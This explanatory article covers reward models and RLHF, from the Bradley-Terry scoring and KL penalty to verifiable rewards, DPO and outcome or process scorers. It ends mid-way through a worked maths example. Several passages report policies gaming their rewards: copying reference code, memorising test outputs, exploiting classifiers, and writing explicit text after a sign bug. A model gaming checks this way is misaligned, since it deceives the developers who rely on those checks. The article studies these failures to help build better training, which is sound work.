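# Reward Models for Generative AI: Scoring Text, Images and Other Outputs

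## What a reward model is and why generated content needs one

A reward model is a trained model that scores the output of a generative AI system. It takes a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a description of a picture, along with the system's response, and returns a number meant to measure how desirable that response is. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several outputs and to train the generative model. Researchers developed the technique with simulated robots and video games. Since 2022, it has been a standard part of turning a raw language model into a chat assistant, and developers now also build reward models for images, video and sound.

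Developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns which text is probable. Probable text is often useful, but this training doesn't optimize for usefulness, so generative models need a reward model. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta with no training beyond prediction. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. All of this is the sort of text that appears near such a phrase on a web page, but very little of it answers the prompt.

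OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the same problem with GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, and attributes it to the same cause, which is that predicting the next word of internet text differs from safely doing what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it replies with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. That reply is a sensible guess if the prompt came from a list of exercises. False or abusive text can also be probable, because people write a lot of it.

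Making the predictor bigger does not fix this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with a reward model. Hired judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Image generators have a similar problem. They learn which pictures tend to go with a caption, but a picture can be typical of its caption and still be one that nobody wants.

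### What the score means

Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things, gets a number called the reward for each try, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The program's rule for choosing what to do is called the policy, which here is the generative model whose outputs are scored. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began, which developers keep to measure how much the policy has changed. In a video game, the reward can come from the game's score, but generated content has no built-in score, so a reward model supplies one.

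Take an invented prompt: "My bicycle tyre goes flat every night. What should I check?" A reward model might score three answers like this.

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Pump up the inner tube and hold it under water; bubbles show where the leak is. Then feel inside the tyre for whatever made the hole. | 2.1 |
| Rubber shrinks in the dark, so tyres lose air at night. There is nothing to check. | 0.4 |
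| My car tyre goes flat every night. What should I check? My football goes flat every night. | −1.7 |

The order looks right, but the score of 2.1 means nothing on its own. The usual reward model learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, each pair labeled with the output a person preferred. Training adjusts the two scores so that the gap between them predicts how likely a person is to pick one over the other. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 1.7 between the top two answers means a chance of 1/(1 + e^−1.7), or about 85%, that a person prefers the advice about the inner tube. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave the gaps unchanged, and Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, that adding any constant to every score changes no predicted preference.

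Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates who will win. Answers to different prompts are like players in two chess clubs that never play each other. A poem that scores 2.8 on another prompt is not necessarily better than the tyre advice at 2.1, because no labeller ever had to choose between them. Developers still choose a zero point for the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by their own labellers averaged 0, which makes the numbers easier to handle. But this sets only the average over many prompts, so an answer that scores 0 on a particular prompt may be good or bad.

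Whether an output is desirable also depends on who is judging it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of one group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

### Why learn the scorer at all?

Training a second model to grade the first is indirect, and the case for it rests on three premises: nobody can write a formula for desirability, people can often recognise a good output anyway, and training needs far more scores than people can supply. All three are true often enough that reward models have become common, but each has exceptions, so someone deciding whether to build one should check whether the premises hold for their task.

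Christiano and colleagues use the example of a robot that scrambles eggs to show why a reward formula is hard to write. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A simple one that roughly captures the task tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Researchers have tried formulas for generated content too. BLEU scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human one, and the Inception score grades generated images. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call such measures poor proxies that produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

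Games are the plain exception, since Atari games keep score and Go has a winner. So is code that comes with unit tests. Where a trustworthy check exists, a learned scorer adds a source of error for little return. (Usually, anyway. In the Atari driving game Enduro a policy earns reward by overtaking other cars, which random exploration seldom achieves. Christiano and colleagues' labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy that learned from them beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. A formula can be correct and still be hard to learn from.)

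The same paper illustrates the claim that people know a good output when they see one. The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They could not easily have written a formula for a backflip or demonstrated one to the robot, whose body was so unlike their own. But they could watch two short clips and say which looked more like a backflip. After 900 such comparisons, made in under an hour, the robot could repeatedly do backflips and land upright.

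Summaries went less well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected 60,000 human judgments of summaries and trained policies on them. The policies became what they call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped its irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model accurately learned the labellers' preferences, and the fault lay in the labels. Asking the same labellers to grade the finished policy would not expose the problem, because they would use the same shortcut.

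In harder cases, the person has no real basis for a judgment. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, folded proteins, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear long after someone has to judge it. A labeller can still choose one of two options in such a case, and that choice looks the same in the data as a well-founded one.

The remaining premise is that people cannot supply enough scores. In their experiments on the style of text, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human comparisons, each among four continuations, so people saw at most 20,000 texts. Training the policy took 2 million scored texts. Labellers in the robot and Atari experiments typically needed three to five seconds to compare clips. At five seconds a text, one person would need nearly 2,800 hours to score the 2 million by hand, and training would have to pause for each score.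 Christiano and colleagues estimate that learning a reward model cut the human contribution by roughly a factor of a thousand. After that reduction, labelling for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so reducing the labelling further would have saved little.

A reward model is useful when there are too many outputs for people to score themselves. Smaller jobs don't need one. Someone who wants one good slogan can read ten candidates and choose. Some training is also small enough for people to give all the feedback directly. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier systems, including a prosthesis controller, that learned only while a person was there giving feedback.

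An alternative is to have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Developers do this too, usually before training on preferences. But it requires people who can produce the output themselves, and Lambert notes that it teaches a particular response, whereas training on preferences also shows the model what to avoid. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, so the result shows that adding comparisons improved on imitation alone, not that comparisons work better by themselves.

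### The RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that trains a policy on the scores of a reward model learned from human judgments. For language models, Ziegler and colleagues set it out in four steps, which later work has varied without changing much:

1. The policy writes several outputs for each of many prompts, and people pick the best or rank them.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They normally start from a language model, so that the scorer can already read, and replace its last layer with one that gives out a single number.
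3. The policy writes outputs to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.
4. People judge outputs from the changed policy, developers retrain the reward model with the new judgments, and the policy trains against the updated scores.

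Developers sometimes skip the last step. It is useful because a reward model learns from an early policy's outputs, and its scores may be worthless on the different outputs a later policy writes. Fresh judgments made a difference in one of Ziegler and colleagues' summary tasks, where labellers preferred the policy trained with them 71% of the time, but made no visible difference in their simpler style tasks. InstructGPT took most of its comparisons from policies that had not yet been trained with a reward model.

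The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are those of the policy and the reference model over possible outputs. The divergence can be estimated by sampling many outputs from the policy, dividing each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats.

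Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If training leaves the policy unchanged, the KL divergence is 0. If the policy now gives the better answer a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gives the better answer, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Practitioners often say "KL distance", which Lambert explains as shorthand for how much the model has changed, while acknowledging that KL is not a true distance because it depends on the direction of measurement. In the 90% case, swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

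During training, the reward for an output y to a prompt x is then

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability under the policy, ρ is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the subtracted part is β times the KL divergence. Say the tyre advice scores 2.1, β is 0.2, and training has made that answer 20 times likelier than it was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.6 and the policy gets 1.5. Had the answer become a thousand times likelier, the policy would get only about 0.7. Chasing a high score pays only while the gain in score outruns the cost of the drift.

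Training penalises drift because the reward model's scores are only trustworthy for outputs like those it learned from. A policy that strays too far can keep raising its score while its outputs get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues give two other uses for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and their style experiments relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since labellers judged style alone. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF systems still use some version of the penalty in 2026.

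### From robots to chat assistants

Before deep learning's recent successes, a 2009 system called TAMER already learned a reward function from a human trainer's ratings, in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Their labellers compared clips one or two seconds long, and with 700 comparisons per task the method nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. On Qbert, the policy trained with real human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A year later Leike and colleagues made reward modelling the centre of a research programme for getting AI agents to act as their users intend. They separated learning what to achieve, the reward model's job, from learning how to achieve it,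 the policy's job. They assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They admit that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer is as hard as finding it, unless the user also asks for an explanation. For work that people cannot judge unaided, they proposed training AI assistants to help, for instance by summarising the plot of a novel written by an AI. They called the problem of policies exploiting errors in the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

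Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style, such as positive sentiment, and to write summaries. InstructGPT extended it to the range of tasks customers gave GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied judgments on about 33,000 prompts, and in January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting models the default on its paid API. ChatGPT, released that November, made RLHF famous. RLHF has since become one stage of a longer process, which Lambert divides into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which are scores from a check such as comparison with a known answer. Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning, to choose training data and to rank a model's candidate answers before a user sees one, according to *A Comprehensive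 Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

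## A small example: scoring text for positive sentiment

In the simplest of their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to write happier continuations of passages of fiction. The policy was GPT-2, after extra training on a collection of books. It received excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. The researchers trained one copy on the scores of a sentiment classifier and another on the scores of a reward model learned from people's choices, then asked people which copy wrote the happier text.

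### A classifier as the reward

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small neural network as a classifier on Amazon product reviews to predict whether each review was positive or negative. It gives a probability p that a text is positive. They used the log odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the reward.

In this invented example, an excerpt ends with a woman opening a letter. In one continuation, she laughs out loud because her sister is coming home, and the classifier gives the continuation a 95% probability of being positive. In another, she puts the letter in a drawer, and the probability is 60%. The first continuation scores ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, and the second scores ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41.

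Unlike the scores for the tyre advice, these scores have a natural zero. For any excerpt, a score of 0 means the classifier rates the text as equally likely to be positive or negative. The scores also have no upper limit. Raising the probability of positive sentiment from 50% to 95% adds 2.94 to the reward, and raising it from 95% to about 99.7% adds another 2.94, although few readers would notice the second change. If the reward were the probability itself, a policy at 95% could gain at most another 0.05.

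Training subtracts the drift penalty from the score. With β at 0.2, as in the tyre example, if the happier continuation has become 150 times likelier, the penalty is 1.0 and its reward falls from 2.94 to 1.94, still well above the duller continuation's 0.41. If the duller continuation's probability stayed the same, the happier one would have to become more than 300,000 times likelier before their rewards were equal.

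When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the policy stopped writing coherent English. It wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" in all six samples they print, even though the excerpts ranged from a woman in love to a man who might have been on an aircraft that exploded. The average score was about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. The classifier had only learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, not to recognize text that is neither.

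They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied outputs. The outputs were more varied but still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly", and scored about the same. The policy needed an incentive to stay close to ordinary text, which the entropy bonus did not provide.

Because the reward was known, the researchers could also test learning from comparisons before paying anyone to make them. They simulated a labeller who always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, trained a reward model on those picks, and used it to train a small GPT-2. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, this GPT-2 scored nearly as well on the classifier as one trained on the classifier directly.

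Anyone with a suitable graphics card can try the classifier half of the experiment. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has a tutorial called *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, in which the smallest GPT-2 is given the first few words of a film review and a classifier trained on film reviews scores the continuation. The reward is the classifier's raw output for "positive", which is −2.73 for "this movie was really bad!!" and 2.56 for the same sentence with "good". (The log odds are this output minus the classifier's output for "negative", which gives −5.06 and 4.85.) Training takes about two hours, and on a sample of 16 reviews the average reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69.

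The tutorial is from an early version of TRL, the company's library for this kind of training. The library's 2026 index, Hugging Face's *Examples*, lists no sentiment task. Many of its entries are maths problems or games such as Sudoku, where a program can check the result. But Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the TRL page for the reinforcement learning algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used, still lists their paper as its first reference.

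### People's choices as the reward

For the second version, workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read an excerpt with four continuations and chose the "most positive and happy" one. Offering four options yields more information for the time a labeller spends reading the excerpt. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which in principle carry more information. But good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy's writing changed. A careless worker could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy if most scores were 7s and 8s.

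Training the reward model raised the score of the chosen continuation relative to the other three. The researchers went through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting the small dataset. They then rescaled the scores so that the reference model's outputs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which closely reproduced the original learning curves, the model reads the excerpt and continuation together and produces a number at every token, and the code keeps only the last number as the text's score.

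Part of the reward was a hand-written rule. The researchers wanted each continuation to end at a sentence break, so any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 got a fixed score of −1. The rule was easy to add but crude, since a gloomy continuation that would have scored −2 could score higher by leaving out the full stop.

The policy then trained on 2 million continuations, 400 for every human comparison in the 5,000-comparison version. Runs with the same β sometimes reached quite different KL divergences, so the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10 nats. In a parallel task, labellers chose the most vividly descriptive continuation, and the target was 6 nats.

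For each of 1,024 new excerpts, three labellers compared continuations from two policies. The table gives the share of excerpts on which the majority preferred the policy trained on 5,000 comparisons.

| Compared with | Sentiment | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 before this training | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
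| Policy trained on 5,000 comparisons, some gathered during training | 50% | 48% |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons made little difference. With 1,024 excerpts, chance can move these percentages by about three points. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that differences between training runs mattered more, though they had no estimate of them. Even 2,500 comparisons gave good results for sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. The reward model could probably already recognise happy text and only had to learn that people wanted it.

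The count of 5,000 understates the human work, however, because it excludes the questions used to check labellers and the discarded answers of those who failed. In a short project, these can easily outnumber the labels used to train the reward model.

### Why people preferred the policy trained on their choices

The 77% is the most useful number in the table for someone deciding whether to reuse an existing classifier. The sample texts suggest why the classifier did worse. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The policy trained on the classifier continued with a boy reporting that a friend had been kidnapped. In all three samples from the policy trained on people's choices, a policeman smiles at the visitors. In another excerpt, a character rises to her feet "as calmly as possible", and the classifier-trained policy continued with lines that would suit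 a hotel review: "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it."

A classifier trained on Amazon reviews measures whether a text sounds as if a satisfied customer wrote it. The labellers judged sentiment more broadly, following instructions to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the mood implied by events. The two measures overlap, so the classifier is a reasonable first guess at what people want. But training a policy on it rewards text that sounds like a positive review, including lines that make no sense in a story.

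The comparison somewhat favoured the policy trained on the labellers' choices, because the same workforce made those choices and gave the final verdicts. The 77% therefore shows that the classifier missed things these labellers cared about, but not that it was bad at judging reviews. For a task like the film-review tutorial, where the classifier's training data matches the text it scores, collecting 5,000 comparisons might gain little.

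The learned reward also seems to have favoured a narrow kind of text. Ziegler and colleagues print nine continuations from each of three models. Seven from the sentiment policy trained on people's choices contain a smile, compared with two from the classifier-trained policy and none from untuned GPT-2. Nine samples prove little, but smiling is an easy way to make almost any scene look happier, and the instructions didn't tell labellers to mark down repeated smiles.

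These results came from labels with low agreement. Two labellers who saw the same four continuations picked the same one only 38% of the time, when random picking would give 25%. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time and with a labeller 44% of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless. The four continuations came from the same model, so several may be about equally happy, which makes the choice among them nearly random. Over thousands of comparisons, random disagreements largely cancel out and leave the preferences that labellers share. Those can include shared biases, which the reward model learns more strongly as more labels are collected.

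### Copied summaries and a reversed sign

Such a habit seems to have hurt the labelling in the summarisation tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time, more often than they had on sentiment, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. The margins of error are wide, but one would expect this pattern if the labellers shared a rule that the researchers did not.

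That rule was probably to choose copied sentences as a shortcut. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), their shorter account of the work, that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

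The policy's summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative lead-in. Untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so Ziegler and colleagues could not conclude that the policy had learned to do this from people through the reward model.

Copying also kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones contained only what the source supported. For untuned GPT-2, the figure was 6 out of 30 on both. The researchers also trained a version first to imitate human-written summaries and then on human judgments. It copied far less, but only 20 of its news summaries and 11 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, because it often paraphrased badly, swapping names or running sentences together. Labellers preferred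 the copying policy to this one 74% of the time on news and 80% on Reddit. The instruction to penalise inaccuracy had therefore worked in a sense, but it left copying as the easiest way to comply.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their labels, and partly the speed at which they collected them. Scale AI had to return new judgments within about half an hour so that the reward model could keep up with the changing policy. By the time a quality check identified a careless worker, some of the worker's answers might already be in the training data. The researchers planned to collect future labels in large batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained. They also suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary, since two labellers who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

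The other failure was a bug. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy earned the most for the text that people would like least. Normally this would produce nonsense, because reversing the whole reward also turns the drift penalty into a bonus for drifting. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, and for the penalty the two reversals cancelled out. In the notation of the previous section, the policy was maximising

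$$-r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

so it still had a reason to write fluent English, but now it looked for the fluent English with the lowest score. The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was happy. The policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt.

A less accurate reward model would have done less harm here, because the policy could seek out the worst text only if the scores identified it well. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested a version of the Andon cord, which a worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller who saw such text could halt training.

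## Choosing where the score comes from

Besides the ready-made classifier and the people's choices that Ziegler and colleagues compared, developers now have several other sources of scores to pick from. The right one depends mostly on who or what can judge the output:

1. If a program can check the output, use the check as the reward, then look for ways to pass it without doing the task.
2. If only people can judge, collect preference pairs. Train a separate reward model if the scores will have more than one use. Otherwise, consider training the policy on the pairs directly.
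3. If the output is a long solution and nobody will know the right answer when the scorer is in use, train a scorer to predict correctness, from labels on final answers or on individual steps.
4. If one model has to do several kinds of task, as chat assistants do, send each prompt to the source that suits it.

A language model that grades outputs against written criteria can replace the people in many of these cases, and sometimes the program.

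### When a program can check the output

A verifiable reward is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a maths problem, the prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the known one. If the program only compares characters, it will reject 0.75 when the known answer is 3/4. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a symbolic algebra library to compare expressions when filtering solutions. For some answers that rules could not match, they asked another language model to judge the model's answer against the known one.

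Answers with several parts can earn partial credit. In *Minerva* (2026), which covers models that classify cyberattacks, a single identifier must match exactly, but a technique with sub-techniques earns structured partial credit, and a list of countermeasures is scored by its overlap with the correct list. If the correct list is A, B and C and the policy writes A, B and D, one common measure divides the two shared items by the four distinct items across both lists, which gives 0.5.

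For code, the check runs the program on test inputs. Good tests take work to build. Guo and colleagues collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, so they had a language model write programs to generate inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions time out. They discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept those that known incorrect solutions failed.

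Rule-based rewards can take longer to compute than rewards from a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits rules with zero latency and unlimited scale, which is about right for comparing two numbers but not for every check. *GSAR* (2026) compares two rewards for training an agent that operates an Android phone, one from hand-written rules and one from a model that judges each action. The rules had to query the device repeatedly, which for most tasks took longer than running the model. The agent's success rate still rose more with the rules, from 26.7% to 32.8%, than with the model, which raised it to 30.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the rules' nearly noise-free signal. However, someone has to write such rules for every task, and the model produced its 3.5-point gain without that work.

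### What a check misses

A policy can pass a check without doing the task, and training will lead it to do so. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write fast programs for graphics chips. In early experiments with a smaller model, the policy often got correct results by copying or calling the reference implementation it was supposed to replace.

The training algorithm can make this worse. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for a prompt and measures how many standard deviations each one's reward is above or below the group's average. If eight of 16 sampled programs pass, each passing program is 1 standard deviation above average. If the task is too hard and only one program passes, by cheating, it is about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and training reinforces it far more strongly. The Kevin researchers switched to a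 more capable starting model for this reason. On tasks that required merging several operations into one, the new model merged the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the standard library. The researchers then gave a reward of 0 to any program that used the library's functional operators.

GRPO has the opposite problem when every output in a group gets the same reward, because no output scores better than the others and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Microsoft AI (2026) first sampled a few responses to each problem when training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, and dropped problems that the model solved too often or too rarely.

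Hidden tests catch a lot of cheating. *X-Coder* (2026) found some kind of hack in 60 of 700 programs written by a model trained on test results. Of these, 56 contained memorised sample inputs with their expected outputs, so they could print the right output for a sample without computing anything. But 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the remaining one also contained a correct algorithm. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models still cheated on visible tests when the problems were harder, but less often, probably because cheating was harder too.

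The tests can be wrong. About 5% of the tests in X-Coder had an incorrect expected output. This did limited damage because the reward was the fraction of tests passed and all eight attempts at a problem faced the same tests, so errors that affected every attempt equally partly cancelled out. Errors don't cancel out when they penalise one valid approach but not another.

Partial credit can make the average reward a misleading measure of progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) concerns programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. The reward gave some credit to programs that built but failed the proof. The average reward rose quickly, but the researchers point out that a policy can raise it without proving any more programs correct. Anyone who gives partial credit should therefore also track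 the share of outputs that fully pass.

Even a perfect check for correctness can pass an answer that is rambling, badly written or reached by faulty reasoning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that having a way to verify answers does not settle what to reward or by how much.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used both kinds of reward

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero using only rules to set the rewards. The rules gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

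Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural reward model for this, either for final answers or for steps. They had observed that policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have required a lot of computing and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's weaknesses were in the things its rules did not measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was limited at writing and open-ended questions. For the full R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. For general prompts it also trained two reward models:

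- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The model scored only the final answer, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning.
- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the reasoning as well as the answer, since either can contain something harmful.

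This is consistent because the amount of training was very different. The last reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because more steps with them led to reward hacking. A learned scorer that would fail over 10,000 steps can still be useful for a few hundred. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, adds that preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

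In that last stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose only from 64.6 to 65.9. The chat gains may overstate the improvement, because both chat tests use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, which made the reward similar to ArenaHard's own grading.

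### A separate reward model, or none

No program can check whether advice about a flat tyre is helpful. A developer who has preference pairs can follow the RLHF loop, or skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

It works because the best policy for a given reward also reveals that reward. In the notation used earlier, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average of r − β log(π/ρ), the reward minus the drift penalty, over its own outputs. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model's probabilities, ρ, and boosting the outputs with high rewards:

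$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*. The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

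$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. DPO therefore treats β log(π/ρ) as the reward of each output, and adjusts the policy until those implicit rewards predict people's choices. For a preferred output y_c and a rejected output y_r, it minimises

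$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Suppose β is 0.2 and training has made the advice about the inner tube 20 times as likely and halved the probability of the claim that rubber shrinks in the dark. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 × ln 20 ≈ 0.60 and 0.2 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.14. The gap of 0.74 corresponds to a 68% chance that a person will prefer the advice. To reach the 85% from the earlier example, training would have to multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 4,900.

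With DPO, a developer doesn't have to train a separate reward model or generate new outputs during training, but also doesn't get a convenient scorer. DPO's implicit reward can score new text, but only after the policy has been trained, and scoring requires running both that policy and the reference model. With a separate reward model, a developer can test the scores before training anything on them, pick the best of 50 answers from another company's model, or add the score to a unit test. A separate reward model can also score fresh outputs as the policy changes, whereas standard DPO trains only on the stored pairs, which may become less and less similar to the policy's current outputs.

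The formula depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so the loss can fall while the policy gets worse at producing the good answer. This happens, for example, if the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one a hundred times less likely. The lost probability goes to outputs that no labeller compared.

I think DPO suits a single policy with a fixed set of pairs, while a reward model is worth the extra work if the scores will be used again. The two methods can also be used together. The Android agent in *GSAR* started from a model already trained with DPO, and both kinds of reward improved it further.

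### Scoring a solution by its answer or its steps

If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check the policy's answer against it during training. A user's new problem has no answer key, but a scorer that estimates whether a solution is right can be used to choose among several attempts.

An outcome reward model learns from the final result alone. Lambert defines it as a model that gives, after every token, the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. For a solution of T tokens, let z be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let p_t be the predicted probability at token t. Training minimises the cross-entropy

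$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[z \log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

A process reward model learns from a label for each step. If a solution has K steps, y_i is 1 when step i is correct and 0 when it isn't, and q_i is the predicted probability that step i is correct, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\right]$$

Some versions add a third label for neutral steps.

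Take this problem: Maya has two £5 notes. She buys 2 tickets at £2 each and shares the change equally among 3 friends. How much does each friend get? A policy writes:

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya has 2 × 5 = 10 pounds. | 1 | 1 |
| Add the number of tickets to the price: 2 + 2 = 4 pounds. | 1 | 0 |
| The change is 10 − 4 = 6 pounds. | 1 | 1 |
| Each friend gets 6 ÷ 3 = 2 pounds. | 1 | 1 |

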